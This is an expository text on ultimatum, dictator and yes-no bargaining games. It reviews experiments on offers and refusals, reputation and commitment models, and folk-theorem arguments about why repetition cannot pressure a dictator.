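A responder can have full power to cancel the division but no influence over it. In the yes-no game, the responder accepts or refuses before he learns the offer. A refusal leaves both players with nothing, as in the ultimatum game, but the proposer can't make refusal less likely by offering more. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2005) studied this game in *Buying a pig in a poke*, where they called it unconditional veto power.

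If the responder accepts with the same probability *q* for every offer *y*, the proposer earns *q*(*p* − *y*) on average, so she earns the most by keeping as much as she can. If she also cares about fairness, she should still choose the division she would choose as a dictator, because her choice only matters when the responder has said yes. The responder might say no because he expects a bad offer, but she can't change that expectation by making a good one.

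*Generosity, Greed and Gambling* (Klempt and Pull, 2009) compared the yes-no game with the ultimatum and dictator games in Jena, Germany. The pie was either €8 or €20. In one version, only the proposer knew which, and she had to offer at least €1. The average offer from the €20 pie was €6.66 in the ultimatum game, €4.06 in the yes-no game and €4.34 in the dictator game. From the €8 pie, the averages were €3.41, €2.00 and €2.12. Ultimatum offers were significantly higher than offers in the other two games, which did not differ significantly from each other. The ranking was the same when only the responder knew the size of the pie, and no responder in the yes-no game refused.

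Ultimatum proposers also took advantage of responders not knowing the size of the pie. They offered 43% of the small pie but only 33% of the large one, since a responder offered €4 couldn't tell whether it was half of €8 or a fifth of €20. In the yes-no and dictator games, where proposers had no reason to disguise a low offer, the difference between the two pies was not significant. So for offers to rise, the responder must be able to destroy the money, and proposers must believe that the responder's answer depends on what they offer.

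### Proposers who choose to allow a refusal

In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009), proposers decided whether the other player could refuse. 33 of 54 online proposers (61%) and 26 of 52 student proposers (50%) allowed refusal, even though a proposer who wants only money should keep full control. So should one who wants to give exactly $4, because as a dictator she can simply give that amount.

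People who chose to be dictators gave more than ordinary dictators, though they should have given less if Shor had merely sorted the generous from the selfish. Among students, those who chose the role gave $3.46 out of $10 on average, compared with $2.66 when the experimenter assigned it. Online, the figures were $4.05 and $2.87. Part of the difference may come from having read about the ultimatum game. Online dictators who read its instructions gave $3.20, and those who also stated what they would have offered in it gave $3.77.

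Shor's explanation is that many people want to give others a voice in the decision. In another version, proposers could keep the whole $10, in which case Shor recruited no second player, but 56% still chose to play the ultimatum game. A wish to avoid responsibility doesn't explain this well, because only 31% of proposers in a separate game handed the role of dictator to the other player.

Allowing a refusal wasn't very risky for these proposers, though. Those who chose the ultimatum game in the original version offered about half on average ($4.86 among students and $5.30 online), and responders rarely refuse half. Few people let the other player refuse when doing so was expensive. Only 10% chose an ultimatum game with $10 to split when the alternative was $8 for each player.

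### How the gap varies across populations

Forsythe and colleagues ran both games under matching conditions, but most experiments include only one of them. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 96 results from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games to compare the two across countries. It included only simple, anonymous games with real money and excluded those in which players had earned their roles. Ultimatum offers averaged 41.5% of the money and dictator gifts 25.3%.

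A working version of *Social preferences across different populations* gives estimates for countries at different levels of economic development. The table shows the estimates for the lowest and highest levels, as measured by an index of income, human development and poverty.

| | Least developed | Most developed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | 42.5% | 38.3% |
| Dictator gift | 36.5% | 20.6% |
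| Gap in percentage points | 6.0 | 17.7 |

The gap is statistically significant only at the upper end. Two other measures of development, the share of people with bank accounts and the ease of doing business, show a similar pattern. Most of the change comes from dictators giving much less in richer countries, while ultimatum offers stay close to 40%.

Cochard and colleagues conclude that people in less developed countries tend to be fairer. But experimenters in richer countries more often work in laboratories, almost always with students, and dictators give less in laboratories than in the field. When the analysis accounts for this, dictators still give less in more developed countries, but the evidence that the gap widens is weaker and significant for only one of the three measures.

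Field research in small-scale societies also makes it risky to treat the gap as a measure of how fair a nation is. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that both ultimatum offers and dictator gifts were higher where people were more involved in markets. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because market involvement is not the same as national development, and a village may differ from its country as a whole.

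### Subtracting gifts from offers

Many researchers use the gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts to measure motives. If dictators give only out of concern for others, and ultimatum proposers have the same concern but also fear refusal, then subtracting gifts from offers should leave the part of the offer due to fear. Cochard and colleagues call this part the "strategic gift". With their averages, it is 41.5 − 25.3 = 16.2 percentage points, or $1.62 out of $10. The remaining $2.53 of the average offer would be due to generosity.

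This calculation assumes that the two motives add up, but they may overlap. Suppose a woman would give $2 as a dictator and offers $4 as a proposer. Subtracting one from the other leaves $2 as the effect of fear, even if fear of refusal would have led her to offer the full $4 had she cared only about money. If she would give $5 as a dictator and also offers $5 as a proposer, the difference is zero, however much she fears a refusal.

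Subtracting dictator gifts from ultimatum offers can also overstate the role of fear. In Fehr and Schmidt's example population, proposers with β = 0.25 offered $4.44 in the ultimatum game but gave nothing as dictators. Subtraction attributes the whole $4.44 to fear, although $1.11 of it came from their dislike of being ahead.

Fear of refusal may well explain more of real offers than we would infer by subtracting dictator-game offers from ultimatum-game offers. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40–50% and refuse nearly all offers well below 20%. Given these refusals, proposers earn the most by offering about 40% or an even split. So a proposer who cared only about money and knew how responders behave would offer roughly what people offer on average. Average offers alone therefore can't show how much of proposers' behaviour is generosity, though this doesn't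 prove that real proposers are selfish.

The two games may also bring out different concerns. After players had made their decisions, Shor used a questionnaire to measure how much they valued following rules (formalism) and good outcomes (utilitarianism). In the dictator game, high scorers on formalism gave about $3.90 on average and low scorers about $1.70, while utilitarianism made little difference. In the ultimatum game, high scorers on utilitarianism offered about $4.80 and low scorers about $3.70, while formalism hardly mattered. The scores are only correlated with the offers, and playing the game could have influenced the answers. Still, if different concerns lie behind the two amounts, the dictator gift can't be used to measure how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fairness. Falk and Fischbacher's model raises a related problem, because in it a proposer may offer more partly to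 reward the responder for accepting voluntarily.

The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts also depends on how much dictators give, which varies between experiments. Güth and Kovács's proposers offered 36% when responders had a full veto and gave 12% when they had none, a gap of 24 points. If they had given 28%, as Suleiman's dictators did, the gap would have been 8 points, even though their fear of refusal was the same. In Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's second experiment, asking people to do what was morally right reduced the gap between the ultimatum and impunity games from 0.47 to 0.03 pence out of 10, although responders' powers had not changed.

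Inferring an individual's motives from one of the games is even riskier. Staffiero, Exadaktylos and Espín (2013) found that responders who would accept an offer of zero were the most generous dictators, although their acceptance alone could suggest that they cared only about money, or at least had no objection to unfairness. Some of them may have accepted low offers because they wanted the other player to have the money, or because they didn't want to waste it.

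*The Ultimatum–Dictator Offer Gap in the Lab* (2025) tested whether combining the two games gives a better measure of individual altruism. In the experiment, 212 people played both games in both roles, did a task in which they could cheat to benefit themselves or a charity, and answered questions about their own altruism. The researchers combined the gap between each person's ultimatum and dictator offers with the size of those offers. This measure did better than the dictator gift alone, but neither was significantly related to altruism in the task or the questionnaire. In an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory, the gap by itself was the best predictor of the questionnaire answers. The gap was also larger among people who behaved more dishonestly, so it is difficult to say what a large gap shows about a person.

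## How a reputation for refusing raises offers in the ultimatum game

A refusal brings a responder better offers only if later proposers learn of it, conclude that he would probably refuse another low offer, and therefore expect to earn more by offering him more.

Suppose each proposer can offer only $1 or $5 out of $10, and every responder accepts $5. Offering $5 earns the proposer $5 for certain. If she thinks the responder will refuse $1 with probability *r*, offering $1 earns her 9(1 − *r*) dollars on average, which is at least $5 only if *r* is 4/9 or less. Suppose proposers estimate *r* at 20% until they hear that the responder has refused $1. If they then raise their estimate to 50%, the next proposer offers $5, because offering $1 would earn her only $4.50 on average. The responder has given up $1 to gain $4. If they raise it only to 40%, offering $1 still earns the next proposer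 $5.40 on average, so she offers $1 again. The responder would have to refuse at least once more to get a better offer.

### Why proposers need some doubt about the responder

A past refusal isn't always a reason to expect another. Suppose everybody knows that the responder cares only about money and will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round he will accept $1 whatever he has done before, because there is no later offer to improve. The tenth proposer can therefore ignore the responder's record. A refusal in the ninth round would then gain the responder nothing, so he accepts $1 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

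The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a story about a chain store, which might fight a competitor in one town to frighten off competitors in others. Kreps and Wilson (1982) point out that thoroughly rational players in such a simple setting have no means of linking one market to the next, despite the strong intuition that fighting is profitable. A little uncertainty provides that link. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that competitors who see even a small chance that the store always fights will stay away until the last few rounds. The number of these final rounds doesn't depend on the length of the game.

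In the ultimatum game, the proposer similarly doesn't know whether the responder always refuses $1. This doubt is reasonable because many people turn down low offers even when they gain nothing by refusing. A responder who cares only about money can pretend to be one of them.

### A patient responder who meets a new proposer each round

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, worked out how much a long-run player can gain from this kind of doubt. He meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but knows everything that has happened so far. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that he always uses the strategy he would most like to commit himself to. Then, if he is patient enough, he earns almost as much in any Nash equilibrium as he would if he could commit. The proof works by calculating what he would earn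 by imitating a committed player, without describing what the players do in equilibrium. Since he could always imitate one, he can't be earning less than that.

In the example with offers of $1 and $5, suppose proposers start by giving a 1% chance that the responder is committed, meaning that he refuses $1 every time. Otherwise he is an ordinary responder, who refuses $1 only when it suits him. Now let him refuse every $1 offer he gets. A committed responder would certainly have refused, so by Bayes's rule

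new probability that he is committed = old probability / *r*,

where *r* is again how likely the proposer thought a refusal was, from either kind of responder. She would not have offered $1 unless *r* was at most 4/9. Each refused offer therefore multiplies the probability by at least 9/4.

| Low offers refused so far | Probability that he is committed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
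| 2 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 11.4% |
| 4 | 25.6% |
| 5 | 57.7% |

The chance that the responder refuses a low offer is at least the chance that he is committed. After five refusals, the chance of another is therefore above 57%, well over 4/9, so the next proposer offers $5. The responder accepts, as either kind would, so the following proposer learns nothing and also offers $5. The responder never has to refuse more than five low offers, however long the game lasts.

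Manea (2016) gives the general formula in the lecture slides *Reputation*. The number of such rounds is at most ln μ / ln π, where μ is the initial probability that the player is committed and π is the highest chance of refusal at which a low offer still pays. Here ln 0.01 / ln(4/9) is 5.68, so there can be at most five such rounds. If the initial probability of commitment were 10%, the limit would be two, and at 0.1% it would be eight.

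Five refusals is the worst case. If proposers were sure that an ordinary responder would take $1, then *r* would be only 1%, and a single refusal would convince them completely. They need as many as five only if they expect ordinary responders to refuse often too, which makes each refusal weaker evidence. As Wolitzky stresses, proposers also only have to expect him to act as if he were committed, even if they don't believe that he is.

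Whether refusing low offers is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ. At worst, all five low offers come at the start, and he earns nothing for five rounds and $5 in every round after that. This is worth as much today as a steady 5δ⁵ dollars per round, which is $2.95 with δ = 0.9 and $4.75 with δ = 0.99. Even in this worst case, refusing is better than accepting $1 every round if δ is above about 0.725.

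The argument assumes that every proposer sees the full record of refusals and cares only about what she earns in her own round, and that the game has no fixed end. It also assumes that all proposers start with at least a 1% suspicion, and that their expectations about how ordinary responders behave are correct, as in a Nash equilibrium.

Levine and Fudenberg proved their result for games in which both players move at once. They add that it needs modifying when one moves after the other, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer. For example, a responder who has only ever received offers of $5 hasn't shown what he would do with $1. This doesn't hurt him, because proposers lack that evidence only while they are offering $5. He also gives up nothing to keep his reputation once he has it, since he only has to accept the $5. A restaurant known for good food, by contrast,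 has to keep cooking well and can be tempted to lower its standards.

In *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013), a long-run player again bargains with a series of short-run players, but what happens when they fail to agree also reveals some of his private information. In this model, the offers he receives do not always respond to changes in his reputation.

The argument gives no reason to expect an even split, either. Suppose proposers can offer any whole number of dollars from $1 to $9, and believe there is a 1% chance that the responder always refuses less than $9. If everyone accepts $9, a proposer can be sure of only $1, so she might keep offering $1 as long as the chance of refusal is at most 8/9. Each refusal then multiplies the probability that the responder always refuses less than $9 by as little as 9/8, and it could take 39 refusals to convince proposers. With δ = 0.9, demanding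 $9 guarantees the responder only 15 cents per round, far less than the $2.95 he could secure by demanding $5. But with δ = 0.99 it guarantees $6.08, compared with $4.75. A more patient responder does better to demand more, and in theory he gets nearly the whole pie as δ approaches 1.

### Reputation in an evolving population

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, derived fair divisions from a different model, in which nobody calculates probabilities. Each player has a fixed strategy (*p*, *q*), offering *p* as proposer and refusing anything below *q* as responder. Both are fractions of a pie of size 1, so *p* here is the offer, not the pie. Players are equally likely to propose or respond, and strategies that earn more become more common, either because people imitate success or because successful players have more offspring.

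In the simplest version there are only two possible offers, say $4 and $1 out of $10. Three strategies matter, which De Silva and Sigmund (2010) call selfish, fair and mild in the later *Public Good Games with Incentives*. Selfish players offer $1 and accept $1. Fair players offer $4 and refuse $1. Mild players offer $4 but would accept $1. A fourth kind, who offer $1 but refuse it themselves, soon die out.

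Nowak and colleagues model reputation by assuming that players who normally make the high offer sometimes learn that a responder accepts low ones, and so offer such responders slightly less on average. The table shows what a player earns from meeting an opponent once in each role. The first figure in each cell is the payoff when players have no such information, and the second is the payoff when they reduce these offers by an average of 50 cents.

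| Player | Against selfish | Against mild | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $10 / $10 | $13 / $12.50 | $4 / $3.50 |
| Mild | $7 / $7.50 | $10 / $10 | $10 / $9.50 |
| Fair | $6 / $6.50 | $10 / $10.50 | $10 / $10 |

Without information, the shares of mild and fair players in a population drift at random, because both offer $4 and, as long as nobody offers $1, both earn the same. Once more than two thirds of the players are mild, a selfish newcomer who offers $1 earns more than anybody else. Selfish players then multiply. Mild players do better against them than fair players do, because they accept the dollar, and in the long run everybody is selfish.

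A reduction of even a few cents stops the drift. In the table, fair players earn 50 cents more than mild ones against both fair and mild opponents, so mild players can't become common enough to let selfish ones spread. In a contest between selfish and fair players alone, information modestly lowers the share of the population that must start out fair for the fair strategy to win, from 40% to 35%. Most of the effect of reputation comes from eliminating the mild players.

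Selfishness is still stable if it is common enough at the start. De Silva and Sigmund find the same two possible outcomes no matter how small the chance that a proposer knows the responder's record. Nowak and colleagues argue that fairness still wins in the long run, because random disturbances will eventually move the population from one outcome to the other, and the fair outcome is harder to leave.

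They also simulated the full game, in which *p* and *q* could take a continuous range of values. Each of the 100 players played about 50 rounds in each role per generation. Whenever a responder accepted an offer, a fraction *w* of the population heard about it. A proposer offered her own *p* or the smallest amount she knew that responder had accepted, whichever was less, and in about one case in ten she tried offering a little less than *p*. When nobody heard about accepted offers, *p* and *q* both settled close to zero. As *w* rose, both approached one half, with *q* slightly below *p*, without the same two players needing to meet twice.

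In this simulation, a responder gets a bad record by accepting low offers. Refusing adds nothing to his record, but it keeps him from becoming known as someone who will take less. Proposers don't need a theory about what kind of person he is, so the model is less demanding than Levine and Fudenberg's.

### The limit on what responders could demand

Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies with *p* + *q* ≤ 1, so nobody could demand more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. They considered this reasonable because people don't think of proposing as the worse role. In a note, they acknowledge that without the limit, a population with full information moves close to *p* = *q* = 1, where proposers give away almost everything.

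If everyone uses the same strategy and accepts the offers they get, the offer *p* must be at least as large as the demand *q*. The limit is *p* + *q* ≤ 1, so *q* can't be more than one half. A proposer who knows the smallest amount a responder will take does best to offer exactly that. The responder then effectively decides the division, which gives him a reason to raise his demand. Demands rise until they reach one half, which is an even split.

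Zisis, Di Guida and colleagues report in *Generosity motivated by acceptance* (2015) that Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard made this objection to the model. André and Baumard argue that the balanced outcome comes from restricting the strategies in advance, and that without the restriction the division would be just as unfair as before, but in the responder's favour. They therefore question whether the model is evidence that reputation explains generosity. Zisis and colleagues reply that reputation does have this effect, and support this with an experiment in which recipients could turn down dictators based on their past gifts. However, the experiment provides evidence about the reputation of givers, so it doesn't justify a limit on what responders may demand.

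The objection is right about fairness, but it doesn't refute the claim about offers. With or without the limit, offers rise from almost nothing when proposers know what responders have accepted. This doesn't explain why offers would stop at half. One possible explanation is that real proposers can often choose another responder. In the model they have to deal with whichever responder they meet, so a responder who demands 90% of the pie never loses a partner because of it.

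### What responders do when proposers can see their record

In *The nature of human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Fischbacher reported an experiment on whether people understand the value of a record of refusing offers. Participants played ten ultimatum games under each of two conditions, dividing 10 units of money in each game, and proposers met a new responder every time. In one condition, proposers knew what their current responder had refused in the past. In the other, they knew nothing about the responder. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept in every game. Some participants started with one condition and some with the other.

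Responders who began without reputations had an average acceptance threshold of about 3 units. When proposers could see their records, the average immediately rose to more than 4, and proposers had to raise their offers. Responders who began with visible records lowered their thresholds as soon as those records were hidden. Of the 94 responders, 82% had a higher threshold when they could build a reputation, and most of the rest kept theirs about the same.

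The speed of the change suggests that responders saw the point of a tough reputation immediately, without trial and error. They clearly noticed whether a refusal could earn them a reputation, and even when it couldn't, they turned down offers below about 3. This counts against the suspicion of some economists that people refuse low offers in one-shot games because they are used to dealing with the same people repeatedly and fail to notice that a refusal can't earn them anything.

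So most of the threshold was there before reputation played a part. This gives proposers the doubt that the theory requires, since they can't tell from a record of refusals whether a responder resents low offers or only wants better ones. The increase was also small. Responders' threshold was a little above 4, which is still less than half, whereas a patient responder in the theory would try for much more. Ten rounds may be too few for that, because a long run of refusals would use up most of the game.

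A refusal can also change the behaviour of the proposer who receives it. In another experiment with ten rounds and new partners, Fehr and Fischbacher found that proposers who had just been refused raised their next offer by 7% of the pie. The next responder benefits, although nobody knows who refused.

Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, tested whether responders refuse partly to teach proposers to offer more. They ran eight rounds with 192 people in Jerusalem and Bonn. Proposers chose between splitting 10 evenly and keeping 8. They never met the same responder twice and had no record of a responder's past choices. In one version, proposers found out immediately whether the responder had refused. In the other, they saw only their total earnings at the end, so they could not learn from refusals during the game.

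Responders often refused the uneven split even when proposers couldn't see the refusal, which Abbink and colleagues attribute to simple resistance to unfairness. They refused more often when proposers could see it, but this difference disappeared towards the end of the game, when few rounds remained in which a punished proposer could treat anyone better. Abbink and colleagues conclude that responders were helping to build a reputation for toughness for the whole group. If responders had simply enjoyed letting greedy proposers know that they were being punished, the difference should have lasted until the final round. A responder who cared only about his own money would have left the reputation-building to others, because he would never meet the same proposer again.

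### Bargaining with the same partner

In *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) found that people who played the ultimatum game repeatedly against the same opponent bargained more competitively and disagreed more often than players usually do when they get a new opponent each round. Besides the "fair" players familiar from earlier experiments, he identified a significant number of "tough" ones. Nowak and colleagues, by contrast, compare repeated play to haggling over a price and say that it makes fair splits more likely. One might also expect reputation to work best when the same two people keep meeting, since the proposer then sees every refusal herself.

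These results are consistent with the argument about a patient responder, because that argument relies on proposers who play only once. Such a proposer has nothing to gain by resisting, so if she is sure that the responder will refuse $1, she offers $5. A proposer who will meet him again has to consider what giving in would cost her in later rounds. Suppose she thinks he will start accepting $1 if she offers it twice more without success. Holding out costs her the $5 she could have had in each of those two rounds, or $10 in total, but then earns her an extra $4 in every later round. It pays to hold out if at least three rounds remain after those two.

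The responder can make the same kind of calculation, so both may refuse to concede. Wolitzky notes that the guarantee for a patient player no longer holds when the opponent is equally patient, and that when the two want incompatible commitments, one would expect something like a war of attrition, in which each holds out until one gives up. In an experiment, this would appear as more disagreement. Slembeck's finding is therefore a reason not to treat reputation as a general remedy for low offers. The responder benefits when only he has a reputation to build, but if the proposer has one too, they can easily waste much of the money.

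### Committing to a refusal in advance

A reputation for refusing makes a responder's threat believable, but it takes time to build, and each refusal costs him the money he was offered. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a bargainer could gain by giving up the freedom to back down, provided the other side knew he had done so. A responder who could commit himself in this way would not have to refuse any offers first, and proposers would know for certain what he would do, without having to guess from his record.

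Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders commit to a minimum acceptable offer in a laboratory experiment in Jena. The pie was €12. If the two players failed to agree, the proposer still got €2 and the responder got nothing, so together they had €10 to gain by agreeing. In the ordinary ultimatum game, responders stated the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers didn't see it. In the commitment game, proposers saw the figure before making their offer, and the responder couldn't lower it afterwards. In a third version, both players could commit at the same time. The 288 students who took part each played one version for 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

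If both players care only about money, the responder in the commitment game should demand €10 and get it, because he now has the advantage that the proposer has in the ordinary game. No responder demanded €10, and most committed to an even split or something close to it. Proposers in the ordinary game were much greedier with the same advantage, and claimed at least €10 on 39 occasions.

Responders still gained from committing. By the last round, the minimum they committed to was about €2.70 higher than the minimum responders would accept in the ordinary game, and they earned about €2.30 more. Proposers earned about the same in both games. Responders could gain without proposers losing because agreement was by then 21 percentage points more likely. Proposers could see the responder's threshold, whereas in the ordinary game they had to guess it and could lose the deal by guessing wrong.

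Reputation lies somewhere between these two games. A record of refusals gives the proposer some idea of what the responder will accept, so it should prevent some mistaken offers, but the refusals that create it waste money. How firmly the responder is committed also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose both a minimum offer and how much it would cost them to go back on it. Proposers conceded more when backing down would have cost the responder too much to be worthwhile.

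Responders may have asked for so little, when they could have asked for almost everything, partly because proposers could retaliate. If a responder demanded €9, the proposer could keep only €3 by agreeing. By offering less than he demanded, she would give up €1 and cost him €9. Responders therefore had to fear a refusal, much as proposers do in the ordinary game.

Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a dislike of unequal payoffs is the whole explanation. The incentives in the two games are almost mirror images, so this dislike should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game about as much as it restrained responders in this one. They think it more likely that people resent having their options taken away, or care that both sides have a fair amount of choice. A responder who commits to a high figure leaves the proposer almost nothing to decide, and may hold back because he expects the proposer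 to mind.

The version in which both players could commit supports the same conclusion. A proposer gains nothing by committing, since she can wait to see the responder's demand and then match it. But proposers did commit, usually to half, and so did responders. By the final rounds, nearly all pairs agreed.

The theory of reputation does not explain why responders' demands should stop near half. In this experiment, responders did not try to take most of the pie even though their threat was perfectly credible and cost them nothing to make. This suggests that the expense of building a tougher reputation was not the only reason for the moderate thresholds in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment. In both experiments, though, a responder's demands mattered because the proposer needed his consent, which a dictator does not need from a recipient.

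## Why repetition and reputation give no hold on a dictator

Suppose a dictator and a recipient play repeatedly in the same roles, with a new $10 to divide each round. The recipient and everyone else who has heard about the game remember every gift. If the dictator cares only about money, he still gives nothing.

### The proof

Let *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on be his gifts in each round. What he earns, valued at the start of the game, is

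(10 − *y*₁) + δ(10 − *y*₂) + δ²(10 − *y*₃) + …

for as many rounds as the game lasts. Only his own gifts appear in this sum, because nobody else does anything that affects it. Each term is largest when the gift in it is zero, and giving nothing in one round never forces him to give more in another. Any plan under which he sometimes gives a positive amount therefore earns him strictly less than keeping everything. So in every Nash equilibrium he keeps the whole $10 in every round.

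In a Nash equilibrium, the dictator can still plan to give money in situations that never arise. For example, he could plan to give $2 in round five if he gave $1 in round four, because he never gives the $1. Subgame perfection rules out such plans, so his only remaining strategy is to keep everything in every round, whatever has happened before.

This argument holds for any number of rounds and any δ, whether the dictator keeps the same recipient or meets a new one each time, and however much anyone knows about his past.

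A little doubt about the other player doesn't change the result either, though it does in the ultimatum game. The dictator's best choice doesn't depend on his beliefs about anyone else. Suppose recipients think there is a 1% chance that he is the kind of person who always gives $5. He could eventually convince them that he is by giving $5 every round, but their good opinion would never earn him anything.

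### Where each reputation fails

A recipient can't acquire a reputation for toughness because she never accepts or refuses anything. A recipient who would turn down $1 if she could and one who would take it both receive whatever the dictator leaves them, so a hundred rounds with either look the same to him. If he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that his recipient is the tough one, he still thinks so at the end, whereas five refusals raised the same probability above 57% in the earlier ultimatum example. Even if she told him that she finds anything below $4 unacceptable and he was certain she meant it, he could still leave her less, because he doesn't need her to accept.

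The dictator acquires a record, but the recipient can't act on it because she has no move. Models of repeated bargaining usually rely on the responder having one. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026), two players repeatedly play a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer offers a high or low amount while the responder simultaneously demands a high or low amount, and each reacts to the other's last move. A dictator couldn't use a strategy like this, because the recipient makes no moves for him to react to.

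### The worst the other player can do

Threats in a repeated game are limited by how much one player can lower another's payoff. Game theorists measure this with the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff a player's opponents can force on her when she responds as well as she can. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects every offer holds the proposer to $0 per round. A recipient in the dictator game can't reduce what the dictator keeps, so the dictator's minmax payoff is the full $10.

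The minmax payoff matters because of the folk theorem. In an endlessly repeated game with patient players, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*, give conditions under which Nash and subgame perfect equilibria allow exactly the same payoffs once δ is high enough, and show how to calculate that δ. Fudenberg and Maskin had already shown that the theorem always holds for two players.

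A simple example shows how this can work in the ultimatum game. The same two people play forever, the proposer offers $5 each time, and the responder refuses anything less. If he ever accepts less, she offers him nothing from then on, and he accepts any offer. Suppose she offers $4. If he accepts, he gets $4 today and nothing afterwards. If he refuses, he loses the $4 but keeps getting $5 offers, which are worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. That is at least $5 when δ is at least 1/2, so he refuses. The proposer can foresee this, so she offers $5.

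The same δ of 1/2 is enough to sustain any other division. If both players expect offers of *y*, the responder would gain less than *y* by accepting a lower offer, while his future offers are worth at least *y*. Two players can therefore continue with offers of $1 or $9, whichever they expect.

Repetition gives even the responder in the yes-no game a hold on the proposer, although he has to answer before he learns the offer. In a single round, his veto has no influence on what she offers. In repeated play, he can say no next time, provided he learns each offer afterwards. *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) shows that if a Nash equilibrium of the single round gives every player their minmax payoff, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for all of them. In the yes-no game, that equilibrium is an offer of nothing and an answer of no, which leaves both players with zero.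 If one low offer would lead to this equilibrium in every later round, the proposer keeps offering $5 when δ is at least 1/2, because $5 in every round is worth at least as much to her as $10 once.

The table compares several of the games from earlier sections, with $10 to divide in each round.

| Game | Lowest earnings the second player can force on the first | Upper limit on a steady gift between patient players |
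|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | $0 | $10 |
| Yes-no game | $0 | $10 |
| Suleiman's game, if 80% of the pie survives | $8 | $2 |
| Impunity game | $10 | $0 |
| Dictator game | $10 | $0 |

In Suleiman's game, the proposer can claim the whole pie and still have $8 if the responder refuses, so she would never agree to give more than $2 every round. As the fraction of the pie that survives a refusal rises towards 100%, this limit falls to zero.

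The folk theorem remains true in the dictator game, but only one outcome meets its conditions. MIT's lecture slides *Repeated Games* (2024) define the theorem as holding when equilibria can come close to every "feasible and individually rational" outcome as the discount factor δ approaches 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. The dictator's minmax payoff is the entire pie, so the only such outcome is the one in which he keeps it all.

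Publicly binding himself would not help the dictator either. The responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment gained by committing to a minimum because proposers saw it and offered more. If a dictator signed a contract to give $4 every round, nobody else would act differently, and the contract would cost him $4 a round. His most profitable commitment would be to give nothing, which he can do without a contract. A patient responder profits from a reputation because it substitutes for a commitment he would like to make but can't. A reputation can't help the dictator in this way because he has no commitment he would gain by making.

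### Taking turns as dictator

A recipient can influence the dictator if she will be the dictator next. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns dividing $10, with no fixed last round and the same δ. They agree to split the money evenly every time, and if either breaks the agreement, both stop sharing for good.

It is Ann's turn. If she shares, she gets $5 in every round, which is worth 5/(1 − δ) today. If she keeps the money, she gets $10 now, nothing in the next round, $10 in the round after that, and so on, which is worth 10/(1 − δ²). Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), sharing is at least as good only if

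1 + δ ≥ 2.

No δ below 1 satisfies this. With δ = 0.9, sharing is worth $50 to Ann and keeping the money is worth $52.63. With an even split, she gives up $5 today in return for $5 in the next round, which is worth only $4.50 to her now, so she loses on the exchange however often they repeat it.

A more elaborate agreement wouldn't help. With δ = 0.9, all the pies together are worth $100 today. If nobody shares, Ann gets $52.63 and Ben gets $47.37, and each can guarantee that amount by keeping everything on their own turns. The two amounts already add up to $100, so any agreement that gives one player more gives the other less than they could get by ignoring it. The same is true at the start of every later round, so taking turns with a constant pie produces no gifts when players value money linearly, meaning that every dollar counts the same.

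Giving can pay if the experimenter turns each dollar given into *m* dollars. Ann then gives up $1 today and gets back *m* dollars in the next round, worth δ*m* to her now, so she is willing to give if δ is at least 1/*m*. If gifts triple, a δ of one third is enough.

The condition is stricter if a coin toss picks the dictator in each round, because Ann might have to wait several rounds for her return. For each dollar the dictator normally gives, she gains an average of (*m* − 1)/2 dollars in every later round. She is willing to give $1 now to keep the arrangement going if δ is at least 2/(*m* + 1), which is one half when gifts triple.

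*Autocratic strategies for alternating games* (2016) has a related result for the donation game, in which a player can give up some payoff to benefit the other. The result concerns strategies that let one player control how the two players' payoffs are related, whatever the other does. When the players take turns, such strategies exist if they discount the future weakly enough. The condition is again slightly stricter when chance decides who moves.

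Ann and Ben can also share a constant pie if money matters less to them the more they have. Say that an amount *x* is worth √*x* to them. Ten dollars is then worth 3.16 and $5 is worth 2.24, so two rounds with $5 are better than one with $10 and one with nothing, unless Ann is very impatient. She prefers to share if

(1 + δ) × √5 ≥ √10,

which means that δ must be at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that they can't sustain an even split, but they can still sustain smaller gifts. With δ = 0.3, for example, each could give about $3.

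This only works if they spend the money in the round they get it. If Ann could save, she could put $5 aside for the next round herself and wouldn't need Ben.

| What a gift does | Lowest δ if they take strict turns | Lowest δ if a coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|
| Moves money within a $10 pie, and every dollar counts the same | None below 1 | None below 1 |
| Becomes three times as large, and every dollar counts the same | 0.33 | 0.50 |
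| Splits a $10 pie evenly, with square-root utility | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Economists have studied cases like the square-root one as a form of insurance. In poor farming communities, a household with a good harvest may help a neighbour with a bad one, even though no court would make it do so. In *Reciprocity without Commitment*, Coate and Ravallion (1993) modelled two self-interested households and worked out the best arrangement the households could sustain. The household with the good harvest is like a dictator who may be a recipient next year.

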